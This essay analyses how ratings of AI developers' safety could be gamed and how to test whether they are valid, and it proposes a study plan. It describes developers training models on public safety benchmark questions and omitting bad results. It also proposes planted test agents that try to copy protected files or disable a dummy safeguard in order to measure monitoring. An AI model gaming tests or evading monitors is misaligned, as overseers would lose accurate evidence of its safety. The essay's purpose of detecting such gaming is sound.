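Research on pollution suggests how a rater might detect deliberate misreporting. Kar and colleagues cite a study of environmental audits in which firms' reported emissions bore little relation to their actual emissions and clustered just below the legal limit. If AI companies' results on dangerous-capability tests often fell just under the thresholds for stronger safeguards, that would be a reason to have someone else repeat the tests. This check works only if companies state numerical thresholds in advance, which they often don't.

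For the simpler kind of omission, a rater can set a fixed list of tests and record one of three entries for each company on each test: the result, "not run" or "run but not published". The last entry would show that a result is missing without forcing the company to reveal details that could help an attacker. The rater would still be relying on the company's word about which tests it had run, so a tester or auditor would need to confirm some of the entries.

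### Training on the test

In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. AI developers could similarly train a model on the questions of any safety benchmark whose questions are public until it gives the answers that score well. This would inflate outcome indicators such as the benchmark collections in the AI Safety Index. It has not been shown to happen, and nobody could detect it from the published scores, because a model that has learned the test gets the same score as one that is safe in general.

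Training on test questions can also make a model safer. A model that learns to refuse a request for help with a weapon is better for it, provided that it also refuses when someone words the request differently. So the rater needs to compare

score on the public questions − score on new questions of the same kind.

If the model's score dropped only from 0.95 to 0.93 on new questions, that would suggest it had learned something general from the training, while a drop to 0.70 would suggest it had mostly learned to answer the original questions, unless the new ones were harder. To rule out a difference in difficulty, the rater can give the new questions to several companies' models and look for one whose score drops much more than the others'.

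The new questions are hard to keep secret because a developer could record them when the rater sends them to a model running on the developer's own servers. Raters should therefore assume that a secret question is safe to use only once. Replacing used questions makes good tests expensive to maintain, which may be why raters rely so much on public ones.

### Moving people from testing to paperwork

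A company can also raise its score without hiding or faking anything, by shifting effort toward what raters measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this happens whenever one person has several tasks and only some are easy to measure. Their example is a teacher paid according to students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test didn't measure.

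In the model, an employer chooses how strongly to reward the measured task, and the worker then divides their effort between the tasks. If the measurement is perfectly accurate, the best reward is

value of more measured work − k × value of more unmeasured work,

where k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If k is large and the unmeasured work is important, the best reward can be zero even though the measured work is useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why people seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing a home renovation on time. The builder would hurry, and the homeowner can't easily measure careful work. A fixed payment works better, provided that the builder is willing to do some good work without a bonus.

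For an AI company, the measured work is writing documents, and much of the unmeasured work is looking for dangers in models. The numbers below are invented, but they show how a rating could do harm. A company has ten people for safety work:

- If h of them test models, safety is 20h − h². The first tester adds 19 points and the tenth adds only one.
- The other d people write documents. Each adds 10 points to the company's document score and nothing to its safety.
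- The rating is a weighted average of the document score and a benchmark score, which stays at 50 whatever the company does.
- The company cares about both safety and reputation, so it maximizes safety + 2 × rating.

When documents make up a share w of the rating, the company's best choice is to assign 10w people to them. In the last row of the table, an audit replaces the benchmark and scores the hidden testing itself, at 10 points per tester.

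| What the rating counts | People writing | People testing | Rating | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% documents, 70% benchmark | 3 | 7 | 44 | 91 |
| 60% documents, 40% benchmark | 6 | 4 | 56 | 64 |
| 60% documents, 40% audit of testing | 2 | 8 | 44 | 96 |

Doubling the weight on documents raises the company's rating by 12 points and lowers its safety by 27. Replacing the benchmark with the audit brings the rating back down to 44 but raises safety to 96. Someone who saw only the ratings would therefore mistake the least safe case for the safest.

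The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the company has a fixed number of people. If it responded to a rating by hiring three more writers instead of reassigning three testers, seven people would still be testing and safety would stay at 91. The second is that documents do nothing for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when doing one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the measured task should be rewarded even more strongly. A company can't honestly publish detailed results of a dangerous-capability test without running it, so rewarding that publication should lead to more testing. But a company can publish a general statement about its commitment to testing without running any tests. Raters who have to rely on documents should therefore favor the ones that a company can't produce without doing the work raters can't see.

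Officials in Indonesia had the same response to uneven measurement and stole mainly in ways that villagers couldn't see. AI companies may be shifting effort toward visible work, but this hasn't been shown. METR judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. That gap is consistent with such a shift, but it could also occur at a company that had never thought about ratings.

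A rater could ask each company how many staff hours it spent testing a model and how many it spent writing about it, and have an auditor check the figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure to one person and tasks that are hard to measure to another. A company could similarly give its testers a budget that the people writing its public documents can't use.

### Influencing the rater

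While the World Bank was ranking countries, it also sold some of them, including China and Saudi Arabia, advice on how to improve their scores. Alfaro and colleagues called this an apparent conflict of interest and recommended that the Bank prohibit the practice. They also learned of several governments that pressured the local experts who supplied the data.

AI companies have similar opportunities. A company can hire a rater as an adviser, pay an evaluator, or offer access that it could later withdraw. For example, SaferAI advised G42, Anthropic pays Accenture, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to see internal evidence. Such relationships could influence any rating that relies on judgment, whether of promises, conduct or results. One may already have changed a score or a finding, but none of these examples shows that.

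In the China episode, staff chose judgments on which experts could disagree and resolved them in China's favor, rather than inventing a figure that anyone could have recognized as false. AI ratings may be vulnerable in the same way because they involve many similar judgments, such as whether a promise deserves 25% or 50%. Small changes can matter a lot when companies' scores are close. An outsider who examined any one of these judgments would probably find it reasonable.

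So it helps to record when a score changed and who asked for the change. The Bank's auditors found that staff had made 112 changes to three editions after circulating the drafts, without documented approval from the department's management. Nine of the changes, the same nine that staff later reported as irregular, had no adequate record of the reason. A rater of AI developers that shows companies their draft scores could publish every later change, with the company's request and the rater's reason. It should also settle its method before it sees any results, and refuse to grade companies it has recently advised.

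Alfaro and colleagues also proposed dropping the overall ranking, partly because it invited interference. Without a ranking, there would have been no reason to move China up seven places. The Bank had rejected the same advice after a 2013 review, arguing that the ranking generated interest and led to more detailed discussion. Both arguments are right, so raters face an awkward choice, because the more attention a headline grade attracts, the more reason a company has both to improve and to cheat.

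### Telling gaming from improvement

A company games a rating to the extent that it raises its score without becoming safer. Studying the criteria and working to meet them isn't necessarily gaming, since ratings are supposed to change what companies do. A change can also improve safety whatever the motive, as when a company hires more testers only to impress investors.

There is reasonable evidence that public scrutiny can produce real change. The audits in Olken's Indonesian experiment reduced actual theft, not just suspicion of it. But those audits combined inspection with publicity, so we can't expect the same result from a rating based only on documents.

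The record of Doing Business is more mixed. Governments clearly cared about it, and some of the reforms it rewarded can help. Alfaro and colleagues cite research on Portugal, where a large cut in the cost of starting a company increased both the number of new firms and employment. But they also cite a review in which two World Bank economists found that most reforms meant to help very small businesses register increased the number of formal firms only modestly at best. Changing a rule helps only if that rule was the obstacle. Neither study shows that the ranking caused the reforms.

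For AI companies, the evidence is weaker still. Meta published a new framework and a safety report after receiving two D grades from the Future of Life Institute. The grades may have contributed, but California's law already required large developers to publish frameworks. It would be easier to credit a rating if companies improved on the scored items before any law required them to, and if outsiders with access found that the companies' conduct had changed too.

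### Which indicators are cheapest to fake

The table lists the indicators from easiest to hardest to fake. This order is a judgment, since nobody has measured how hard each one is to fake. It also assumes that the company's model is widely used, because a company with few users can have a clean incident record without any effort.

| Indicator | Easiest way to raise it without becoming safer | Cost to the company | Has an AI company done it? |
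|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment-based: a published promise | Copy wording that scores well, or make the promise too vague to break | A few days of writing; more if the state can fine it for a breach | Vague promises are documented; an intent to game ratings is not shown |
| Behavior-based: a self-report | Leave out bad results | Little, unless an employee or tester contradicts it | Omissions are documented; an intent to game ratings is not shown |
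| Outcome: a public benchmark | Train the model on the questions | Some training time, and perhaps a model that refuses harmless requests | Possible, not shown |
| Perception-based: experts' opinions | Move staff from hidden testing to visible work | Months or years of building a reputation, which one scandal could undo | Possible, not shown |
| Behavior-based: conduct checked by an outsider with internal access | Choose a friendly auditor, or threaten to withdraw access | High, because the auditor may refuse or go public | Possible, not shown |
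| Outcome: harm recorded by courts, researchers or users | Keep victims and witnesses quiet | Highest, because too many people outside the company know | Possible, not shown |

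## What evidence would show that a rating is valid

An indicator that is hard to fake can still measure the wrong thing. To test whether it does, researchers need to compare the ratings with a criterion, preferably a record of conduct that didn't exist when the rater gave the score. Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI developers. Ratings of companies' environmental conduct are easier to test, because many American companies must report their toxic emissions to the government.

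### KLD's ratings and later pollution

KLD (Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini) was an early and influential rater of corporate responsibility. Its analysts gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental "strengths" and seven "concerns". The strengths were largely policies and programs, such as a strong pollution prevention program. The concerns were largely past bad conduct, such as heavy emissions or substantial fines.

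Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested KLD's ratings of 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003. They estimated how one extra concern in a company's rating related to its fines, spills and emissions, comparing companies of the same size in the same industry and year. The fines and spills came two years after the rating. The emissions were from the year of the rating, but the government published them two years later, so KLD couldn't have seen them when it rated the companies.

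| Outcome | Change with one extra concern | Change after also adjusting for the company's past results |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly tripled | +33% |
| Value of fines | +69% | +50% |
| Number of fines per year (average 1.06) | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | +2.6 points | +2.1 points |

All of these changes are statistically significant. An extra strength had no large or significant link with any of the outcomes. Even the pollution prevention strength did not significantly predict lower emissions or fines. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, so subtracting one from the other, as many researchers did, hid useful information.

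The most demanding test in the paper compares the rating with the public record. A rating that summarizes the past well should predict the future as well as the past does, and better if its analysts can also judge management. A model with past emissions, company size, industry and year explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions. KLD's rating did worse, since replacing past emissions with all 14 KLD items lowered the figure to 74.5%. Adding the KLD items to the model with past emissions raised the figure only to 83.2%, so an investor with access to the government's data would have learned almost nothing more about emissions from KLD.

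KLD also missed many of the worst polluters. It flagged 81% of the 31 companies with the highest total emissions for substantial emissions, but only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales.

These results favor past conduct over policies, and a plain record over an analyst's summary of it. Chatterji and colleagues point out that simple rules have outperformed expert judgment in many other fields, from college admissions to medical diagnosis. But they measured only harms at American facilities, so their study was unlikely to detect the value of a strength such as an innovative green product.

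### Later tests

Marshall, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *"E" Ratings and Negative Environmental Performance*, tested eight environmental ratings, including KLD's, against government enforcement actions, environmental lawsuits and toxic releases. The ratings mostly failed to predict these outcomes. Only two of the 24 combinations of rating and outcome one year ahead were significant even at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. Sharp downgrades were more useful, as companies in the worst tenth for rating changes at KLD, RepRisk, Sustainalytics or S&P Trucost tended to have more trouble later. Large upgrades were not consistently linked to better conduct.

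The correlations between the eight ratings in this draft seem oddly low, though, with none above 0.048. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) found an average correlation of 0.53 between the environmental scores of six raters, four of which also appear in the draft. An error in matching ratings to companies could explain the difference, and it would also make good ratings look useless. The results for downgrades are evidence against a complete mix-up. Still, the failure of the ratings themselves shouldn't count for much until someone explains the low correlations.

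Policies may also need more than two years to change what a company does. An early draft of *Tilting the wrong firms?* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2022) reported that promised improvements had not materialized even 15 years later. The new version (Bams and van der Kroft, 2026), which uses data on 9,130 companies in 77 countries, finds that companies with higher aspirations do improve over time, although the ratings it examines still track aspirations strongly and performance only weakly. Because the two versions reach such different conclusions, the question is unsettled. Even the more optimistic finding is little help to AI raters, because a promise that takes several years to affect conduct comes too late for the models on sale today.

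A rating can also change the conduct it measures. In the early 1990s KLD began to rate companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of pretax profits to charity. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, by Lewis and Carlos, found that these companies then cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% to about 1.5%, while the other companies didn't respond. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money. Anyone who checked the rating against later donations would have found it too favorable, although it was accurate when KLD issued it.

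The result covers only philanthropy, and AI companies may be happy to look careful. But an AI company whose investors think it spends too much on safety could react the same way. A validity study should therefore keep its scores sealed until the outcomes are known.

### What rating agencies disagree about

To measure why raters disagree, Berg and colleagues compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Unlike ESG performance, creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, which is the probability of default.

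The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- 56% came from measurement. For example, one agency might judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.
- 38% came from scope, because some agencies covered matters that others left out.
- 6% came from the weights the agencies gave each category.

They also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. Because of this effect, the rater's identity explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they accounted for the company and the category.

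Nobody has done the same calculation for AI ratings. The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind looks like a difference in scope. If differences in measurement cause most of the remaining disagreement, as they do for ESG ratings, AI raters will gain little by arguing over weights and would do better to agree on what counts as evidence that a company tested a model properly.

### Measuring one thing in different ways

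Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out a stricter test than agreement between two raters. It requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods that are as different as possible. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and agree more than measures of different traits do.

Their examples include a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The children apparently rated each classmate based on a general opinion that had little to do with what the test measured.

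For AI companies, the traits could be safety testing and the handling of staff concerns, and the methods could be a panel's grades and an audit. The correlations below are invented to show two possible results.

| Comparison | Panel can tell the traits apart | Panel has one general impression |
|---|---|---|
| Panel on testing, audit of testing | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Panel on testing, audit of staff concerns | 0.2 | 0.4 |
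| Panel on testing, panel on staff concerns | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In the last column, the panel's grade for testing is no better a guide to testing than to how the company treats worried employees.

The current grades would probably do poorly on this test. The average correlation between domains in the Future of Life Institute's Index is 0.85, and audit results are unlikely to correlate that strongly with any domain's grades. Failing the test wouldn't prove the grades worthless, since Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were typical.

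To compare the two kinds of evidence, a researcher would add a behavior-based indicator, a checklist of published test results, and see whether it agreed with the audit better than the panel's perception-based grade for testing did. The result would favor whichever kind of indicator agreed better.

### Experiments on the people who grade

Removing company names would help to show how much reputation affects a grade. Reviewers would recognize a full evidence file at once, so they should grade short extracts, such as a reworded whistleblowing policy or a description of how a company tested one model. Each reviewer would see some extracts with the name and others without it, and then guess the companies behind the unnamed ones. The effect of the name is

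average grade with the name − average grade without it.

A reviewer who knows that a company has broken its promises has good reason to mark down its new policy, so a large difference between the named and unnamed grades isn't necessarily bias. The researcher also has to compare both sets of grades with audits. If the named grades were closer to the audit results, reputation would contain real information, which would support using perceptions in ratings. If the unnamed grades were closer, raters should judge the evidence of conduct and ignore which company produced it.

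Invented companies avoid the problem of recognition entirely. A researcher could write eight files that cover every combination of strong or weak promises, careful or careless testing, and good or bad press. If all seven panelists graded every file, there would be 56 grades, 28 for careful companies and 28 for careless ones. Suppose that the panelists' grades vary by about half a grade point (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the files. The effect of careful testing would then have a margin of error of roughly

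2 × 0.5 × √(1/28 + 1/28) ≈ 0.27 grade points,

which is precise enough to detect a change from a C to a C+.

If good press raised grades more than careful testing did, that would be strong evidence against relying on the panel's perceptions. If testing had the largest effect, the panel's opinions would mostly reflect behavior, at least when the file describes it accurately. The panel could also grade the same files every year to check whether its standards had changed. This would be a more direct check than V-Dem's experiment with the order of its questions.

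### Forecasts and surprise audits

Experts can explain almost any scandal after it happens. It is much harder to write down beforehand which companies will have one. Raters could register forecasts on specific questions, such as whether an audit will find that a company finished its dangerous-capability tests before most of its staff began using a model. A simple score for each forecast is

(forecast probability − result)²,

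where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no, so lower is better.

A test of validity should compare experts' forecasts with forecasts based only on the companies' records. If the experts' forecasts were more accurate, that would favor perception-based indicators, perhaps because experts hear things that never reach the public record. If the forecasts based on records were more accurate, the result would resemble that of the KLD study. It would make sense to correct everyone's forecasts for general optimism or pessimism before comparing them, because the political scientists' forecasts in Little's study were too pessimistic but still informative.

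Public incidents are a poor test of these forecasts because companies control much of what the public learns about them. Audits are a better test, especially if they happen at random times, because a company that knows the date can finish its overdue tests the week before. If each company had a one-in-six chance of an audit every month, it would get two a year on average and could never assume that its audits for the year were over.

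Comparing announced and surprise audits would also help test whether a rating is valid. If scores based on documents matched the results of announced audits but not surprise ones, the documents would mainly reflect what companies do when they expect an audit. If the published record predicted the results of surprise audits, the case for behavior-based indicators would be much stronger. If only the experts predicted them, that would favor perception-based indicators. METR's review of Anthropic is one reason to expect some gap between documents and practice.

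### Nine companies are very few

With nine companies, a rank correlation has to reach 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation equals 1 − Σd²/120, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks, so the squared differences can add up to at most 36 for the correlation to reach 0.70.

A useful rating could easily fail this test. If the true correlation between a rating and companies' conduct were 0.5, a study of nine companies would find a significant result only about 22% of the time. Finding one 80% of the time would take about 30 companies, or nearly 90 if the true correlation were 0.3. A significant result from nine companies would also overstate a true correlation of 0.5, because only estimates of 0.70 or higher reach significance.

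Researchers could get more data by studying model releases. If each company released four models, there would be 36 releases to compare. But the same people, policies and budgets are behind all four, so the releases aren't independent. A common approximation for the number of independent cases they are worth is

number of releases / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of releases per company and ρ is the correlation between releases from the same company. If ρ is 0.6, the 36 releases are worth about 13 independent cases. Adding more releases soon stops helping. However many models the nine companies released, they would never be worth more than 9/0.6 = 15 cases.

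Scores for individual commitments are not independent of one another. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* contains 480 scores, but the 30 scores for one company reflect the same management, and the 16 scores for one commitment reflect how easy that commitment is to keep. Treating them as 480 independent cases would make patterns look more statistically significant than they are.

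Releases give much more useful evidence of validity when the rating changes from one release to the next. A researcher could check whether audits find more problems when a company's system card is less detailed than usual for that company. This comparison controls for everything that stays constant about the company, including its reputation. Later models still inherit data and safeguards from earlier ones, so the researcher should group releases by company in the analysis rather than treat them as independent.

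### A criterion for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

The hardest problem is that the harm people worry about most has never occurred, and larger samples wouldn't solve it. Suppose each of nine companies had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of ten years without one would still be about 40% (0.99⁹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe would also be compatible with an annual risk of up to 3.3% per company, which few people would accept.

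Smaller accidents are the most obvious substitute for major ones. *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (2021) describes BP's long history of environmental and safety incidents before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, including a refinery explosion, pipeline leaks in Alaska and frequent safety violations. A rater who followed those incidents would have had good reason to worry. But people chose BP as an example after the disaster, and other oil companies may have had similar records without a disaster. AI incidents have the further problem that honest companies report more of them.

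Raters can also test a rating against audited conduct. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it planned, whether anyone could stop a release, and whether managers acted on bad results. A rating that predicts these things is a valid measure of care, but it is a valid measure of safety only if that kind of care prevents catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues state a similar assumption when they say that better frameworks could mean substantially more safety, provided that framework quality correlates with lower risk.

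Planted problems may be the best available criterion, because the researcher knows the right answer. With the company's permission, auditors could have a test agent inside its systems try to copy protected files or switch off a harmless dummy safeguard, without warning the staff who watch for such behavior. If the company caught 45 of 50 attempts, its true detection rate would probably be between 79% and 96%. A low rate would be very worrying, but a high rate would be only moderate evidence of safety, because a dangerous model might behave quite differently from a test agent.

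None of these substitutes can show that a highly rated company is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. To show that, researchers have to argue in three steps, from the rating to the company's conduct, from conduct to smaller failures, and from smaller failures to disasters. They can test the first two steps on AI companies, but for now evidence for the third has to come mostly from other industries.

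### A complete study plan

The study would test whether experts' opinions or published records of conduct better predict what auditors find. It would take two years and cover the nine companies in the Index.

1. **Questions.** Before the study begins, the researchers publish ten yes-or-no questions about conduct. Examples are whether the company finished its planned tests before broad internal use, whether it gave outside testers the access it had promised, and whether its monitoring caught at least four of five planted problems.
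2. **Forecasts.** Before each half-year, 20 experts who haven't seen an evidence file estimate the chance of a yes for every company and question. The researchers also make forecasts from published records of conduct, from published promises and, once there is one, from the company's previous audit. An outside organization keeps all the forecasts sealed.
3. **Audits.** Each company gets one surprise audit every half-year, on a random date. Auditors don't see the forecasts. At two weeks per visit, the 36 audits would take 72 weeks, so one team could do them all.
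4. **Calibration.** The first year's 180 answers show how to turn records and promises into probabilities, and how far to correct the experts for optimism or pessimism.
5. **The main test.** In the second year, the researchers calculate the average error of each set of forecasts at each company. If experts and published records were equally good, either one would win at eight or more of the nine companies only 3.9% of the time. The study therefore declares a winner only if one of them does so.
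6. **The panel.** The same experts also grade the eight invented companies, which shows whether conduct, promises or press coverage drives their opinions.
7. **Publication.** The researchers publish every forecast and score at the end, whatever the result, and withhold only details that could help an attacker.

Counting wins by company is crude, but it doesn't treat 180 answers from nine companies as independent. It also means the study could miss a real difference. If experts had an 80% chance of beating the records at any one company, they would get at least eight wins only 44% of the time. So a result without a winner would not show that the experts and the records are equally good.

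If the experts' ratings predicted the audits best, that would justify paying more attention to informed opinion, particularly if the test with invented companies showed that experts base their grades on conduct. If the published records predicted best, raters could rely on a checklist of conduct and use a panel mainly for cases the checklist doesn't fit. If promises predicted the audits as well as records do, scoring frameworks would be a reasonable, inexpensive substitute. And if the previous audit was the best predictor, as past emissions were when compared with KLD's ratings, raters would help most by getting audit results published.

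The companies would have to agree to all this, and the surprise audits would probably make them behave better than companies nobody audits. At least six companies would have to take part. With five, even if one set of forecasts were more accurate at every company, the result wouldn't be statistically significant, because that would happen by chance 6% of the time.
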